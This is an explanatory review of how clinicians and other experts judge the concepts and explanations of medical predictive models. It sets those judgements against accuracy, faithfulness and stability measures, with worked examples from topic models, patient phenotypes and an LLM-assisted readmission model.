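# How clinicians and other experts judge the concepts and explanations of predictive models, and how their judgements compare with accuracy and stability

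## What experts are asked to judge, and the measures their judgements are set against

A predictive model in medicine uses a patient's hospital records, such as laboratory values, scans or notes, to estimate a probability, for example that the patient has a certain disease, will die, or will be readmitted within a month. Developers mostly judge these models by accuracy, but over the past decade many have also published explanations of what their models rely on, so that doctors can check them. Far fewer researchers have shown such explanations to doctors and recorded their judgements, and a few have done the same with other professionals, such as fraud analysts.

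*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers working on cost-effective health care built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned from the data that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors believe that asthma puts pneumonia patients in particular danger, so they treat these patients aggressively, and the treatment keeps deaths down in the records. A model that uses the asthma rule should therefore predict better on patients from the same hospitals than a model without it, but it would be dangerous as a guide to who can safely go home. A doctor who read the rule would see the problem, whereas testing the model's accuracy on more of these patients would not expose it, because they had the same aggressive treatment.

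### Concepts and explanations

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and that a model uses or represents when it predicts, such as "has asthma" or "history of drug use". An explanation is any account given to a person of why a model made a prediction, such as a list of concepts, a heat map laid over a scan or a written reason.

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and an ordinary neural network can learn to predict the grade directly from the image. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a set of concepts from the image, then uses only those concepts to make its final prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 data points from a large osteoarthritis study to train a network that scores each X-ray on ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing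 of the joint space, and computes the grade from those scores. A doctor can read the concept scores and overrule them. In chest X-ray models of this kind, which Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) describe in *xAI-CV*, a physician can change the value for "effusion" (fluid around the lung) and see how the classification changes. However, somebody has to label every concept on a large set of images, and basing the prediction on a few scores can reduce accuracy, although Koh and colleagues found theirs competitive.

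A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end, with a network that is already trained and concepts that nobody has specified. Suppose the ordinary knee network turns each X-ray into a list of 500 internal numbers, few of which mean anything alone. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a weighted sum of patterns:

internal activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₀₀d₄₀₀₀

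Each d is a fixed pattern over the 500 numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern in one image. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active terms low, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one X-ray. Each of the 4,000 units is a feature. A researcher then looks at the X-rays on which, say, feature 1,207 is strongest. If they all show bone spurs, the feature gets that label and becomes a candidate concept. If they have nothing visible in common, it remains unlabelled. An expert reviewing a sparse autoencoder therefore has to judge whether any name fits a feature, whereas a bottleneck model's concepts are named in advance and the expert can judge whether the scores match those names.

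### Measures that need no expert

The most common measure of prediction after plain accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a model gave risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three patients who died, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who survived, it ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, cite 0.93 for a strong chest X-ray classifier. Only the order of the risks matters, so halving everyone's risk doesn't change the AUC. The AUC also doesn't measure the reasons behind a ranking, so a model could contain the asthma rule and still score well.

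Models with named concepts are also scored on concept accuracy, which is how often the model's label for a concept matches a human annotation. This measure can easily mislead. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) built a concept bottleneck model that grades pain from photographs of sheep. Its eight concepts come from a veterinary scale and describe the face, such as ear flat, ear rotated and eye partly closed. Across 1,941 annotated ears, eyes and noses, the model named the right state 80.1% of the time. A program that always named the most common state for each part of the face would score 86.9% without ever reporting a sign of pain. Most of the sheep are not in pain, most ears are flat and most eyes are open, so the pooled figure mainly measures how well the model recognises normal states.

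Balanced recall corrects this by calculating the share of each concept's true instances that the model found, then averaging those shares. The sheep model scores 56.3% on this measure, compared with 42.9% for the constant answer. It found 58.7% of the partly closed eyes and 52.5% of the rotated ears, even though only 9.1% of ears were rotated. The pooled figure therefore understated this model's performance, and it would have made a useless model look good.

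The most severe nose state on the scale, an extended V shape, occurs only once in the dataset, and the model missed it. Yet across twelve test images, the model assigned that state to six of eleven noses, all of them relaxed according to the annotators, and treated it as evidence of *no* pain. The model had evidently learned a visual cue associated with healthy sheep and mislabelled it. This did little harm to prediction, but a vet reading the explanation would see the most severe nose state given as a reason for judging the animal healthy.

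Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained the same model without the concept annotations. Its agreement with the true pain grades barely changed (0.528 against 0.524 on kappa, a chance-corrected score explained below), but concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. A prediction score can therefore stay about the same even when a model's concepts no longer match their names.

Stability is the extent to which the same concepts or explanations recur when developers retrain the model or the data change slightly. Authors use the term differently. Nguyen and colleagues mean that a small change in the input should not substantially change the explanation. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, distinguish repeatability across model runs, consistency across neighbouring frames of one scan, and transfer to other operators, devices and hospitals.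 Retraining is a difficult test for learned concepts because each run typically starts from different random numbers. If two runs each produce ten concepts and share six, the overlap is six out of fourteen distinct concepts, or 0.43, but the two models may well have the same AUC. A panel of doctors who approved the first list would not have judged four of the concepts in the second.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model relied on. The usual test is to remove the features the explanation names and check whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, those features were not important. For heat maps, Nguyen and colleagues describe a deletion test, which blanks out the most highlighted pixels step by step and tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls, and an insertion test, which adds them to an empty image and tracks how quickly it rises. However,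 an X-ray with a black patch is unlike any image the model was trained on, so some of the fall in confidence may occur because the image is unfamiliar.

The sheep study gives an example from a model built before the bottleneck model. This earlier model compared each part of the face with phrases from the pain scale, then produced a tidy map of which phrase it had attended to and a fluent sentence naming the signs. Removing the phrases one at a time shifted its output score by about 0.0001, on a scale where scores run from roughly 1 to 10. The model had spread its attention almost evenly over the four phrases available for each part of the face, so the phrases contributed practically the same thing to every image, and differences in score came almost entirely from the photographs.

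However, a removal test does not check whether concepts are named accurately. The bottleneck model trained without annotations would pass easily because its classifier uses only the eight concept scores, even though those scores do not track the signs they are named after.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what an expert believes or expects, while faithfulness is how well it fits the model. The asthma rule is faithful but implausible, and the sentence about the sheep's ears was the reverse.

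An expert who sees only the explanation can judge only its plausibility. This limits what almost any rating study can establish, since plausible explanations can be unfaithful to the model. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* notes that heat maps from networks with random, untrained weights can look much like those from trained ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a practical danger, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes clinicians trust the advice more than they should.

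The value of an expert's rejection therefore depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the model, which the expert cannot see. A doctor who objects to the asthma rule has found a fault in the model if the explanation is faithful; otherwise the fault is in the explanation method, and the model may be fine. An odd-looking concept may also be real but not yet noticed by medicine, which is a reason not to treat plausibility as a simple score to maximise.

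### Levels of evaluation and the tasks experts get

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the standard way of sorting these tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They hold that an evaluation should match the claim it supports, and they distinguish three levels of evaluation.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the size of a decision tree or the number of concepts in a list. In a passage quoted in *Explanation from Specification* (2020), Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly for kinds of model that have already been validated, and say the difficulty is knowing which proxy to use.

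In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three such tasks: choosing between two explanations, predicting the model's output from the explanation (forward simulation), and working out what change to the input would alter that output (counterfactual simulation).

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real job. For a diagnostic system, according to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), this would mean asking doctors to diagnose with the system's help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. This is the most convincing level of evaluation and the most expensive.

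Many studies with clinicians fall between the levels of evaluation, because the raters are real experts but the task is not one they do in their work. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) acknowledge this in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They wanted to run an application-grounded study of a warning system for heart failure, but no clinic was using the system yet, so they interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals about three static explanations of one patient's risk. Such interviews can show what experts think of an explanation, but not whether they would make better decisions with it.

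Expert studies use a handful of protocols.

- On a rating scale, experts score each concept or explanation, often from 1 to 5, for how meaningful, useful or trustworthy they find it.
- In a forced choice, they see two explanations of the same case and have to pick one.
- In an odd-one-out test, researchers slip a foreign item into a group and see whether the expert can spot it.
- In review during model building, clinicians accept, reject or edit concepts before the model is final, so their verdict changes the model itself.
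- When experts learn to score a concept, they study examples of something a model has found and then try to recognise it by eye in new cases.
- With measured decisions, researchers compare how accurately or quickly experts decide with the explanation and without it.

The wording of the question matters as much as the protocol. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* sorts clinicians' evaluations by understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of decision support systems and found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, but often added mental effort and fitted poorly with how clinicians reason. Higher confidence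 is useful only if clinicians are also right more often, so Shi and colleagues want it measured alongside accuracy and error detection.

Studies also differ in what they ask experts to compare an explanation with. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, read 128 papers that had tested explanations on people. Many asked only for a yes-or-no answer on whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with a plainly worse baseline that had grammatical errors or faulty logic. Some used only two or three domain experts, and many did not disclose how the participants were connected to the authors. A sounder design includes concepts from a rival method, or random ones, and hides from the raters which method produced each item, which is called blinding. Without blinding, raters who are colleagues of the developers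 may know which answer the developers want.

### When raters disagree

If two cardiologists give the same concept opposite verdicts, it is hard to say that "experts" find it meaningful. Inter-rater agreement is how far different experts give the same item the same rating. Raw agreement exaggerates it, since two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

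kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. For example, two raters might judge 30 concepts. Both call 24 of them meaningful, and they disagree on the other six, with each rater calling a different three meaningful.

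| | B: meaningful | B: not meaningful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meaningful | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| A: not meaningful | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 3 | 30 |

The two raters agree on 24 of 30, or 80%. Each says "meaningful" 90% of the time, so if they answered independently, both would say it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and neither would in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Agreement expected by chance is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

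High average ratings and low kappa can therefore occur in the same data. A paper could truthfully report that its clinicians found 90% of the concepts meaningful and that they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Each rater rejects three concepts, but the zero in the table means that they reject none in common, so anyone using their verdicts to remove bad concepts would get two lists with no overlap.

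Kappa can also mislead, but in the opposite direction, because it depends on how often the raters accept concepts. If the raters still disagree on six concepts but jointly accept 12 and jointly reject 12, raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.60. A low kappa among high ratings may therefore mean that the raters cannot tell good concepts from bad, or that there were hardly any bad ones to find. It is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Including some concepts known to be nonsense would help, which is another argument for controls.

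Researchers also use kappa to compare a model with reference labels, as in the sheep study. A model that labelled every photograph in that study "no pain" would be right 69% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

### How seldom anyone asks

Most work on explanations is never evaluated by experts. Suh and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms such as "user evaluation" and were left with 128, or 0.7%. The search must have missed some studies, but they estimate that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. The count covers all fields and all kinds of participant, including students.

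In medicine, how often experts assess explanations varies a good deal by specialty. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease models. Of these, 127 reported accuracy and 82 reported AUC. Only 16 used an explicit explanation method, and in none of those had clinicians comprehensively validated the explanations. Two studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or with expert judgement, but neither provided an explanation. In ultrasound, Shi and colleagues counted 387 studies with some explanatory component. Ten reported an assessment by experts or readers, four a quantitative test of faithfulness or stability, and three a test of clinical usefulness. Shi and colleagues worked mainly from abstracts and database entries, so they may have missed evaluations described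 only in the full text. For cardiac models, Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies, 11% of which relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

Reviews of cancer and dental imaging give much higher figures than the ultrasound count. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, read the full texts of 371 studies and found that 104, or 28%, validated their explanations mainly through experts or users. Another 74 mixed methods, usually including expert feedback. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports clinician or expert review in 28 of 61 studies. Part of the gap surely comes from reading whole papers, and part from broader criteria, since the cancer review counted interviews, surveys and usability tests.

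Fotopoulos and colleagues found that experts typically assessed only whether an explanation looked reasonable, and that studies seldom combined these assessments with a stricter test of fidelity. In the dental review, 16 of the 61 studies had readers assess cases or model outputs in a structured way, and none of the quantitative evaluations met the review's definition of a formal test of faithfulness.

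## Physicians judging topics found in clinical records

Asking experts whether something looks reasonable is a weak test because they can hardly give a wrong answer. Researchers who study topic models use the stricter odd-one-out test.

A topic model learns a set number of topics from a collection of unlabelled documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The model describes each document as a mixture of topics, so a hospital report might be 70% a topic whose most likely words are "glioblastoma", "frontal lobe" and "mri scan", and 30% a topic about blood pressure.

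A topic, like a sparse autoencoder's feature, is useful to a doctor only if the doctor can name it from its words. Topics can also be inputs to a predictive model. *Using phrases and document metadata to improve topic modeling of clinical reports* (Speier, Ong and Arnold, 2016) cites earlier work that used them to predict depression, infection and death.

Developers often score topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model assigns to the words in documents left out of its training. This doesn't require an expert, but it also doesn't measure whether the topics make sense to anyone.

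### Finding the intruder

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models with better likelihood also have more meaningful topics. They trained three kinds of model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about how topics mix within a document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that topics vary almost independently of one another. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to occur together, as film and theatre might in a newspaper.

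Their word intrusion task tests whether the words of a topic belong together:

1. The researchers pick a topic and take its five most probable words.
2. They add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition keeps raters from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
3. They shuffle the six words and ask a rater which one doesn't belong.

Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick apple. Given car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they have to guess. The score for a topic is its model precision:

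model precision = (number of raters who pick the true intruder) / (number of raters)

If seven of eight raters answer correctly, a topic's precision is 0.875, while guessing among six words gives about 0.17 on average. A topic can also score below chance. One of the New York Times topics had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters agreed that "taxis" was the intruder, but the model had put that word in the topic itself, so at most one rater can have found the real intruder and the topic's precision is at most 0.125.

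Topic intrusion tests whether the model has assigned sensible topics to a document. Raters see the document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the most weight in that document, and the fourth is an intruder chosen at random from those with little weight. The score, called topic log odds, depends on how bad the mistakes are:

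topic log odds = average over raters of log(weight of the true intruder / weight of the topic picked)

A correct answer contributes log 1, which is 0. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and a rater picks a topic with a weight of 0.20, that answer contributes log 0.05, or about −3.0. Six correct answers and two such mistakes average −0.75. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because its subject is specific, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored poorly.

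Each cell in the table below gives the two conventional measures. The first is the average log likelihood per word, where closer to zero is better. The second is the average rank the model gave to the words that occurred, where lower is better.

| Articles and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 50 | −7.3214 / 784 | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| New York Times, 100 | −7.2761 / 778 | −7.2647 / 762 | −7.2834 / 785 |
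| New York Times, 150 | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / 756 | −7.2382 / 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 / 962 | −7.5332 / 937 | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 / 936 | −7.4385 / 880 | −7.4748 / 952 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 / 930 | −7.3872 / 852 | −7.4355 / 945 |

The correlated topic model has the best rank in five of the six rows and the best likelihood in three. Chang and colleagues describe it as generally the best predictor, which is fair, though its margins are thin on the New York Times articles. It did worst with human judges. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat the correlated model on topic intrusion. Across the models, higher likelihood went with lower model precision.

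Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that their test accounts for part of the correlated model's poor result. The intruder is a probable word from another topic, and in this model that topic may be closely related to the one being shown. The intruder would then be harder to spot, even if the topic shown was perfectly clear.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who earned between 7 and 15 cents for ten questions. They needed no special knowledge, and the researchers had removed all proper nouns from the articles because early versions of the task required too much general knowledge. Technical words could not be removed from clinical notes in the same way, because most of the content is in those words.

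### Physicians and students

Arnold, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating topic model interpretability from a primary care physician perspective*, showed topics from clinical reports to primary care physicians and a comparison group of graduate students, whom they also call laypersons. They trained three LDA models, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on a large collection of reports. Participants looked for the word that did not belong in a topic in one task, and judged how well topics represented a report's contents in the other.

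The model with 150 topics had the best likelihood, but participants were most accurate at finding the intruding word in topics from the model with 100. This repeats the earlier finding, now with medical text and with doctors among the judges. In the second task, participants did about equally well with all three models. Arnold and colleagues compared the models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired scores, and compared the physicians with the students using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank above the other's. The physicians did significantly better in both tasks. A significant difference isn't necessarily a large one, but it does show that the result of an intrusion test depends on who takes it.

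Suppose a topic's top words are "furosemide", "edema", "ejection", "diuresis" and "bnp", and the intruder is "tamoxifen". A physician would recognise five words related to heart failure and one breast cancer drug. A student who knows only two of the six words would have to guess, and a panel of such students would give this coherent topic a precision near 0.17. A low score from lay raters can therefore mean either that the topic is incoherent or that the raters don't know the vocabulary. Lay raters might still be good enough for choosing between two models if their ignorance lowers both models' scores equally, but it wouldn't if one model had learned more technical topics than the other.

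Even when a physician succeeds at the intrusion test, the topic may not be of clinical interest. A topic made up of words from a hospital's standard consent form, for example, would pass easily.

Speier, Ong and Arnold worked on a later model that learns phrases as well as single words and uses details such as the patient's age and the type of report. They trained it on 20,120 reports from patients with brain cancer, lung cancer or stroke. In an ordinary LDA model, "lobe" was a top word in four topics, two about the brain and two about the lungs. The new model separated "frontal lobe" from "lower lobe", which seems like a change physicians would welcome. However, they measured the quality of the topics by likelihood, on which the less readable model had scored better in the physician study. They also used the topics to identify each patient's disease, with 99.8% accuracy. Reports on stroke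 and lung cancer have such different vocabularies that topics could probably separate them even if a doctor could not name every topic.

Likelihood and expert opinion do sometimes agree. In *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes*, Cohen, Aviram and colleagues (2014) addressed the habit of copying old notes into new ones, which makes an ordinary topic model count the same text many times. They built a version of LDA that allows for copying and compared it with ordinary LDA run on all the notes, on one representative note per patient, and on notes stripped of repeated paragraphs. They found that their version did better on held-out likelihood, on an automatic coherence score and in an assessment by physicians.

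*Correction* (2014), a notice that fixed two swapped figures, reprints a pair of breast cancer topics that makes the physicians' preference easy to understand. The topic from ordinary LDA had "eye", "glaucoma", "colonoscopy" and "albuterol" (an asthma drug) among its leading words, and the experts preferred the new version's topic. Copying probably harms both fit and meaning, so correcting for it improves both. Raising the number of topics, however, can improve fit by splitting themes more finely than a reader finds useful.

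### Marking patient groupings as meaningful

Similar methods can find groups of patients in coded records, using counts of diagnoses and prescriptions instead of words. Researchers call these groups phenotypes and hope some are real subtypes of a disease. They usually check the groups by direct annotation, in which a clinician marks each one as clinically meaningful or not and often names it.

Perros, Papalexakis and colleagues (2018), in *SUSTain*, did this for heart failure. Their data covered 3,497 patients, 396 kinds of diagnosis and 367 kinds of medication, over the year before and the year after each patient's first heart failure diagnosis. For each combination, the method approximates how often a patient received a medication for a diagnosis:

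count(patient i, diagnosis j, medication k) ≈ Σᵣ λᵣ · aᵢᵣ · bⱼᵣ · cₖᵣ

Here r indexes the groupings. The score a measures how strongly the patient belongs to grouping r, and b and c measure the same for the diagnosis and the medication. The positive whole number λ scales the whole grouping. The scores a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 5, because doctors are used to such clinical scores and would find a value like 0.0373 hard to interpret.

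Somebody still has to decide how many groupings to look for, and Perros and colleagues used stability. They tried every number from 5 to 20, each with 20 different starting points, and compared the lists of diagnoses from each pair of runs:

dissimilarity = (1 / 2R) · (2R − Σⱼ maxₖ C(k, j) − Σₖ maxⱼ C(k, j))

R is the number of groupings, and C(k, j) is the correlation between grouping k in one run and grouping j in the other. The formula finds the best match for every grouping, in both directions, and measures how far those matches fall short of a perfect correlation. Two runs that produce the same groupings in a different order have a dissimilarity of 0. If every best match had a correlation of 0.8, the dissimilarity would be 0.2. The researchers used this measure to choose 15 groupings, then took the 15-grouping solution that best fitted the data.

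A cardiologist judged 13 of the 15 topics clinically meaningful and related to heart failure. The largest topic covered 26% of the patients and contained only two items, cholesterol-lowering statins (score 3) and disorders of lipid metabolism (score 1). The cardiologist named it "hyperlipidemia". Other labels included diabetes, depression, atrial fibrillation, and hypertension that is harder to control. The method fit the data about 8.6% better than a conventional factorisation that the researchers had trimmed to be equally concise.

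The 87% makes these results look stronger than they are. Any doctor would recognise high cholesterol together with the drugs that treat it, but that does little to show that heart failure has a subtype of this kind, which is what the study was looking for. Only one cardiologist rated the groupings, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The study compared fit with a conventional method, but the cardiologist didn't rate that method's groupings and might have accepted just as many of them. The stability score covers all 15 groupings together, so it doesn't show whether the two rejected ones were the ones that changed from run to run.

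Researchers can also screen topics for stability before experts judge them. *Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a study in which LDA produced 250 topics from notes on dementia patients. The researchers identified 224 of these topics as stable, and domain experts then sorted the stable topics into 72 categories, such as medication delivery and hospital care. That is about three topics per category, so a topic can reappear reliably when the model is retrained and still largely duplicate another.

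A yes-or-no verdict on a whole grouping also doesn't show which parts of it are wrong. *Temporal topic model for clinical pathway mining from electronic medical records* instead had three doctors grade the top 20 terms of each topic as very relevant (2), relevant (1) or not relevant (0). The final measure divides each grade by log(j + 1), where j is the term's position in the list, so the grade of the first term counts twice as much as that of the third. The doctors' votes decided each grade, which gives a single score but leaves out any disagreement between them.

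### Automatic scores for specialised text

*Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs*, a study of electronic health records, compares 3,210 models. It describes human evaluation as ideal but not feasible on that scale, so it uses an automatic "interpretability score", which multiplies coherence by diversity. Coherence measures how strongly a topic's top words are associated in the text, and diversity measures how little the topics overlap. If ten topics have ten top words each and 90 of those 100 words are different, the diversity is 0.90.

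*Patient Triage by Topic Modeling of Referral Letters* limited its evaluation by human raters to the model with the highest coherence and classification accuracy, to save money. If coherence is a poor guide to what people find clear, the raters may never have seen the clearest model. Doogan and Buntine, in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle*, had similar doubts about relying on coherence for specialised collections, because the human tests on which developers base automatic scores differ so much from how people use topics in practice.

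*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) checked both automatic scores against the judgements of ten undergraduate philosophy students who had studied philosophy of science. The study used 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and tested six kinds of topic model, each with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics.

Five students did word intrusion, with four topic words and one intruder. The other five did a new task, Topic Word Mixing, which tests whether people can tell topics apart. A student sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. In half the questions the words are the top eight from a single topic, and in the other half they are the top four from each of two topics. The researchers chose pairs of topics that were close in meaning to make the task demanding. They also put half the words in bold. In the mixed questions,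 the bold words all came from one topic, so students did not have to sort the words themselves.

The students agreed about equally often in the two tasks, 80.3% of the time for intrusion and 77.1% for mixing. After correction for chance, which plays a larger part when there are only two possible answers, their agreement was 0.688 for intrusion but only 0.270 for mixing. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of telling such similar topics apart, but it is still a reason to have less confidence in the mixing results.

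Coherence predicted word-intrusion results poorly. Top2Vec, a method that places words and documents in a common space and finds clusters there, had the highest coherence at every size, from 0.72 to 0.80, but students found the intruder in its topics only 69.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the six methods. BERTopic, another clustering method, had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest success rate, 90.0%.

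Prouteau and colleagues checked whether differences in how closely the intruders resembled the topic's own words explained the ranking. Closer intruders were harder to spot, as Chang and colleagues had suspected, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). Adjusting for similarity did not change the order of the methods, and Top2Vec probably had the easier intruders anyway.

Diversity matched scores on the mixing task better, but only partly. Top2Vec had almost perfect diversity and the best mixing score, 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The CFMF method produced more diverse topics than its variant CFMF-emb, but students were better at telling the variant's topics apart. The remaining methods had similar mixing scores despite clear differences in diversity. The margins of error were wide throughout.

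Choosing a model by the score from the health records study, coherence times diversity, would have led to the wrong choice for these readers if the aim was topics whose words belong together. Top2Vec with 25 topics scores 0.79 (0.79 × 1.00), but the students found only 61% of its intruders, the lowest figure for any of the 18 models. BERTopic with 10 topics scores 0.41 (0.52 × 0.79), and the students found all of its intruders. That result rests on only ten topics and five students, and no study covered here makes the same comparison with physicians and clinical notes.

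## Clinicians rating concepts for heart failure readmission

A concept written as a question, such as "Does the patient have substance dependence?", doesn't need a name before a doctor can judge it, unlike a topic. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) used such questions to predict which heart failure patients would have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Four clinicians then rated the concepts without knowing which method had produced each one.

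Choosing a bottleneck model's concepts before training works for knee osteoarthritis, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons patients return to hospital. Each reason can also be worded in many ways. "Smoking status", for example, could become "has quit smoking" or the broader "substance use". Feng and colleagues therefore developed BC-LLM, a method in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, writes new candidate concepts during training.

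### How BC-LLM searches for concepts

The readmission model is a logistic regression with five inputs:

log odds of readmission = θ₀ + θᵣr + θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + θ₃c₃ + θ₄c₄

Here r is the risk predicted by a model the hospital already had. Each c is the answer to one question about the patient, normally 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the θ's are weights learned from the data. The language model (a version of GPT-4o approved for confidential records) reads the patient's notes and answers the questions. It can give a probability when a note is unclear.

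Before the search starts, the language model extracts short keyphrases from every note, such as "diabetes". A simple regression finds the phrases that best predict readmission, and the language model turns these into four starting concepts. The search then takes the four concepts in turn and tries to replace each one:

1. The algorithm drops the concept and picks a random half of the training patients. In this half, it finds the keyphrases that best predict the errors left by the remaining concepts.
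2. The language model sees those keyphrases and the remaining concepts, and proposes about ten replacements. An example prompt tells it to avoid near-duplicates and questions to which the answer is almost always yes, such as whether the patient is sick.
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for each patient.
4. The algorithm uses the other half of the patients to decide whether a new concept should replace the old one.

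For a single proposal, the probability of accepting the new concept is:

α = min{1, p(y_B | y_A, new set) / p(y_B | y_A, old set)}

In this formula, y_A is the readmission outcomes in the half of the data used for the proposals, and y_B is those in the second half. Both probabilities are also conditional on the notes. The ratio compares how probable the second half's outcomes are under the two sets of concepts, once the model has learned from the first half. The algorithm always accepts the new set if it makes these outcomes more probable, and accepts it 20% of the time if it makes them one-fifth as probable. With 500 patients in the second half, a ratio of one-fifth corresponds to an average loss of only 0.003 in log likelihood per patient, so small differences in fit strongly affect the chance of acceptance. The full method picks one of the ten proposals at random, favouring those that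 fit the second half well, and then applies a similar test.

Splitting the patients means that the language model can propose concepts using some patients' outcomes, and the algorithm can test those concepts on the other patients and reject them if necessary. If the language model proposed concepts from general knowledge alone, many would be irrelevant and the algorithm would spend most of its time rejecting them. If it used all the outcomes, the acceptance ratio would always be 1, because no data would be left to test the proposals.

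BC-LLM's search produces a series of concept sets, known as posterior samples, rather than a single best list. BC-LLM then averages the predictions from these samples. The share of samples that contain a concept indicates the strength of the search's support for it.

### Adding concepts to an existing risk score

Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. The hospital's data science team had already built a readmission model from laboratory results and flowsheet values (measurements staff record during a patient's stay), and wanted to know whether doctors' notes would add anything. Feng and colleagues trained BC-LLM on 1,000 patients and tested it on another 500, using the two sections of each discharge summary that describe the events leading to the hospital stay and the stay itself.

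They compared it with two other ways of finding concepts with a language model. One-pass summarisation turns the predictive keyphrases into concepts and never revises them. Boosting shows the language model some patients whose outcomes the current model predicted badly and asks for another concept, but it can't revise concepts it added earlier.

The original model had an AUC of 0.60. Adding BC-LLM's concepts raised it to 0.64 (interval 0.58 to 0.70), while the other concept methods reached 0.59. BC-LLM's interval includes the scores of all the other models, and a gain of 0.04 is weak evidence in a test of 500 patients. The improvement could still be real. Because every model scored the same patients, a paired comparison could detect a smaller difference than the interval can.

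Low scores are common for this task, but the 0.60 baseline may still be unusually weak. *Predicting 30-Days Hospital Readmission for Patients with Heart Failure* describes the poor performance of readmission models as one of the main challenges in heart failure. *Bayesian Priors From Large Language Models Make Clinical Prediction Models More Interpretable* reports an AUC of 0.78 for an original readmission model at the same hospital. That model predicted readmission for any cause and used 3,451 features, which may explain the difference. Notes that add 0.04 to a baseline of 0.60 might add less to a model that already scores 0.78.

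### The blinded ratings

The clinicians received 23 concepts and features in random order and scored each as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) in answer to the question "How clinically relevant is the candidate concept with determining a patient's readmission risk?" BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those of every other method averaged 2.1 or less. With four clinicians rating four concepts, a difference of 0.4 is equivalent to raising about six of the 16 ratings by one step.

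The comparison with the two rival concept methods is the most useful part of this result because they also used a language model. Fluent medical wording alone therefore can't explain BC-LLM's lead over them.

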